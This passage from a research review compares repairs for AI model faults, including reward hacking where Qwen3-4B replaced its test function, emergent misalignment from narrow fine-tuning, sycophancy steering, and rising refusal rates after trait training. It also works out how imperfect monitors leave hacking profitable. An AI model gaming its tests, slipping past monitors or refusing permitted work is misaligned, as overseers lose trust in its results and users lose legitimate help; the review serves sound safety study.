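The gains also partly persisted when a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice. On five health evaluations, that prompt lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful advice, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

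In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the trait-trained one. This comparison can't show whether the smaller drop came from the traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

The training also had drawbacks. Refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations and from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't explain all the gains, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used real traffic. Their prompts looked least like tests, though these evaluations may also differ in other ways. Because the researchers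 did not diagnose any particular fault, the study offers little guidance on the three evaluations where the model did worse.

### Repairs compared on the same fault

An improvement is more informative when researchers try several repairs on the same fault. *Steering RL Training* compares repairs for reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, which could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Without a repair, the model hacked 79 percent of the time after training. The researchers either penalized attempts that a monitor flagged as hacks or excluded them from training. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and exclusion reduced it to 0.9 percent. The models trained with these repairs also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

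Real monitors make mistakes. An honest attempt that failed the tests earned 0.5 points for correct formatting, and so did a hack that the monitor caught. A hack that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, the average hack earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than the reward for an honest failure, so training can still favor hacking. One of three runs with such a monitor learned to hack. A probe that was only 80 percent accurate during training prevented hacking in all three of its penalty runs. A language-model judge with about 50 percent accuracy still gave some protection because it caught most hacks, but its false alarms seem to have held back learning. Preventing hacking apparently depends more on the share of hacks caught than on overall accuracy.

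In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared ways to stop narrow fine-tuning from making Qwen2.5-7B broadly misaligned. One method penalized departures from the original model's predictions. Another steered the model toward an "evil" direction during training, so that its weights would shift less in that direction. A third mixed in 5 percent benign examples, selected because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did.

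The table brings these results together. Figures for broad misalignment are averages over four datasets, with one training run for each.

| Fault and repair | Effect | Side effects | Cost | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance: remove 30,000 pairs | Down 63% | Slightly more needless refusals | $30 for ranking, plus a new DPO run | Untested |
| Harmful compliance: swap their labels | Down 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics | The same | Untested |
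| Reward hacking: penalize hacks | 79% → about 0% | None found | A perfect monitor | Untested |
| Reward hacking: exclude hacks | 79% → 0.9% | None found | A perfect monitor | Untested |
| Reward hacking: inoculation prompt | Varied widely between runs | Some loss of coding ability | Negligible | Untested |
| Broad misalignment: penalize change | 18.8% → 1.6% | Could not learn redefined arithmetic symbols | Negligible | Fragile in earlier work |
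| Broad misalignment: steer toward "evil" in training | 18.8% → 0.8% | Prevented reinforcement learning from improving mathematics | Under one GPU-hour | Untested |
| Broad misalignment: inoculation prompt | 18.8% → 11.5% | None on harmless tasks | Negligible | Untested |
| Broad misalignment: add selected examples | 18.8% → 1.0% | None on harmless tasks | 5% more data, plus scoring | Untested |
| Various faults: reward good traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations | More refusals | 5% of the training data | Partly held |

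The selected examples seem to be the best overall choice for broad misalignment, although they left the model less coherent than the steering did. Steering can also have side effects, which the comparison should include. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66 to 91 percent, but with strong steering toward "evil", accuracy fell to 38 percent.

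Steering a finished model also looks worse once researchers count side effects. Genadi and colleagues found that steering attention heads reduced sycophancy more effectively than a prompt asking the model to stay truthful. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured 11 kinds of side effect in two Gemma models and found no steering method better than prompting overall. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), asking for one style changed another. Steering corrected the unwanted change less than a prompt did (19.2 points against 28.5) and weakened the requested style more (21.9 points against 13.5). Developers can't predict such effects just by comparing steering directions. Across 67 behaviors, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that similarity between directions explains at most 23 percent of how steering one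 behavior affects another.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), retraining repaired a misaligned agent more than steering did, but neither repaired it fully. Fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the agent's misalignment score to 40.8, while the best steering reduced it only to 50.4.

The last column of the table has few results, which is a serious gap because companies often fine-tune models further. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested steering built into a model's weights. The edit persisted through later fine-tuning, but the behavior sometimes reverted anyway, so checking that a repair is still in the weights is not enough to show that it still works. Changes to pretraining text have a better record. When Tice and colleagues continued training their models on multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' alignment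 generally stayed at the same level. Even a repair that lasts may only hide the fault until a cue brings it back, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Where an investigation stops

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out in 1990 that every cause of an accident has causes of its own, so investigators need a rule for when to stop. He argued that in practice they stop at a familiar event they know how to remedy. If they want to assign responsibility, they stop at a person who made a mistake and could have acted differently. The physician Richard Cook writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents usually require several failures together. He attributes the search for a single "root cause" to the need for blame.

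Company post-mortems follow the same pattern. xAI's explanation of Grok's posts about South Africa stopped at an unauthorized change, which implies that somebody broke the rules. An investigator could also have asked why a single edit could reach every user. xAI's explanation of the extremist posts in July stopped at three lines of a prompt, and OpenAI's explanation of the goblins stopped at a reward. The companies could simply remove those lines and that reward. But OpenAI's account of GPT-4o covered both the training signals and the decision to launch despite expert testers' doubts.

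Stopping the search for causes at something one can change is sensible if the aim is a quick repair. Treating that point as the whole cause is a mistake, because the other conditions then stay in place and can contribute to the next failure. Stopping at a person to blame is usually worse, since disciplining an employee does not change how the model responds to a bad prompt.

Unlike plane crash investigators, AI companies can rerun a failure with one condition changed. They could then change conditions in combination and publish how much each contributed to the failure, including the conditions they have decided to keep.
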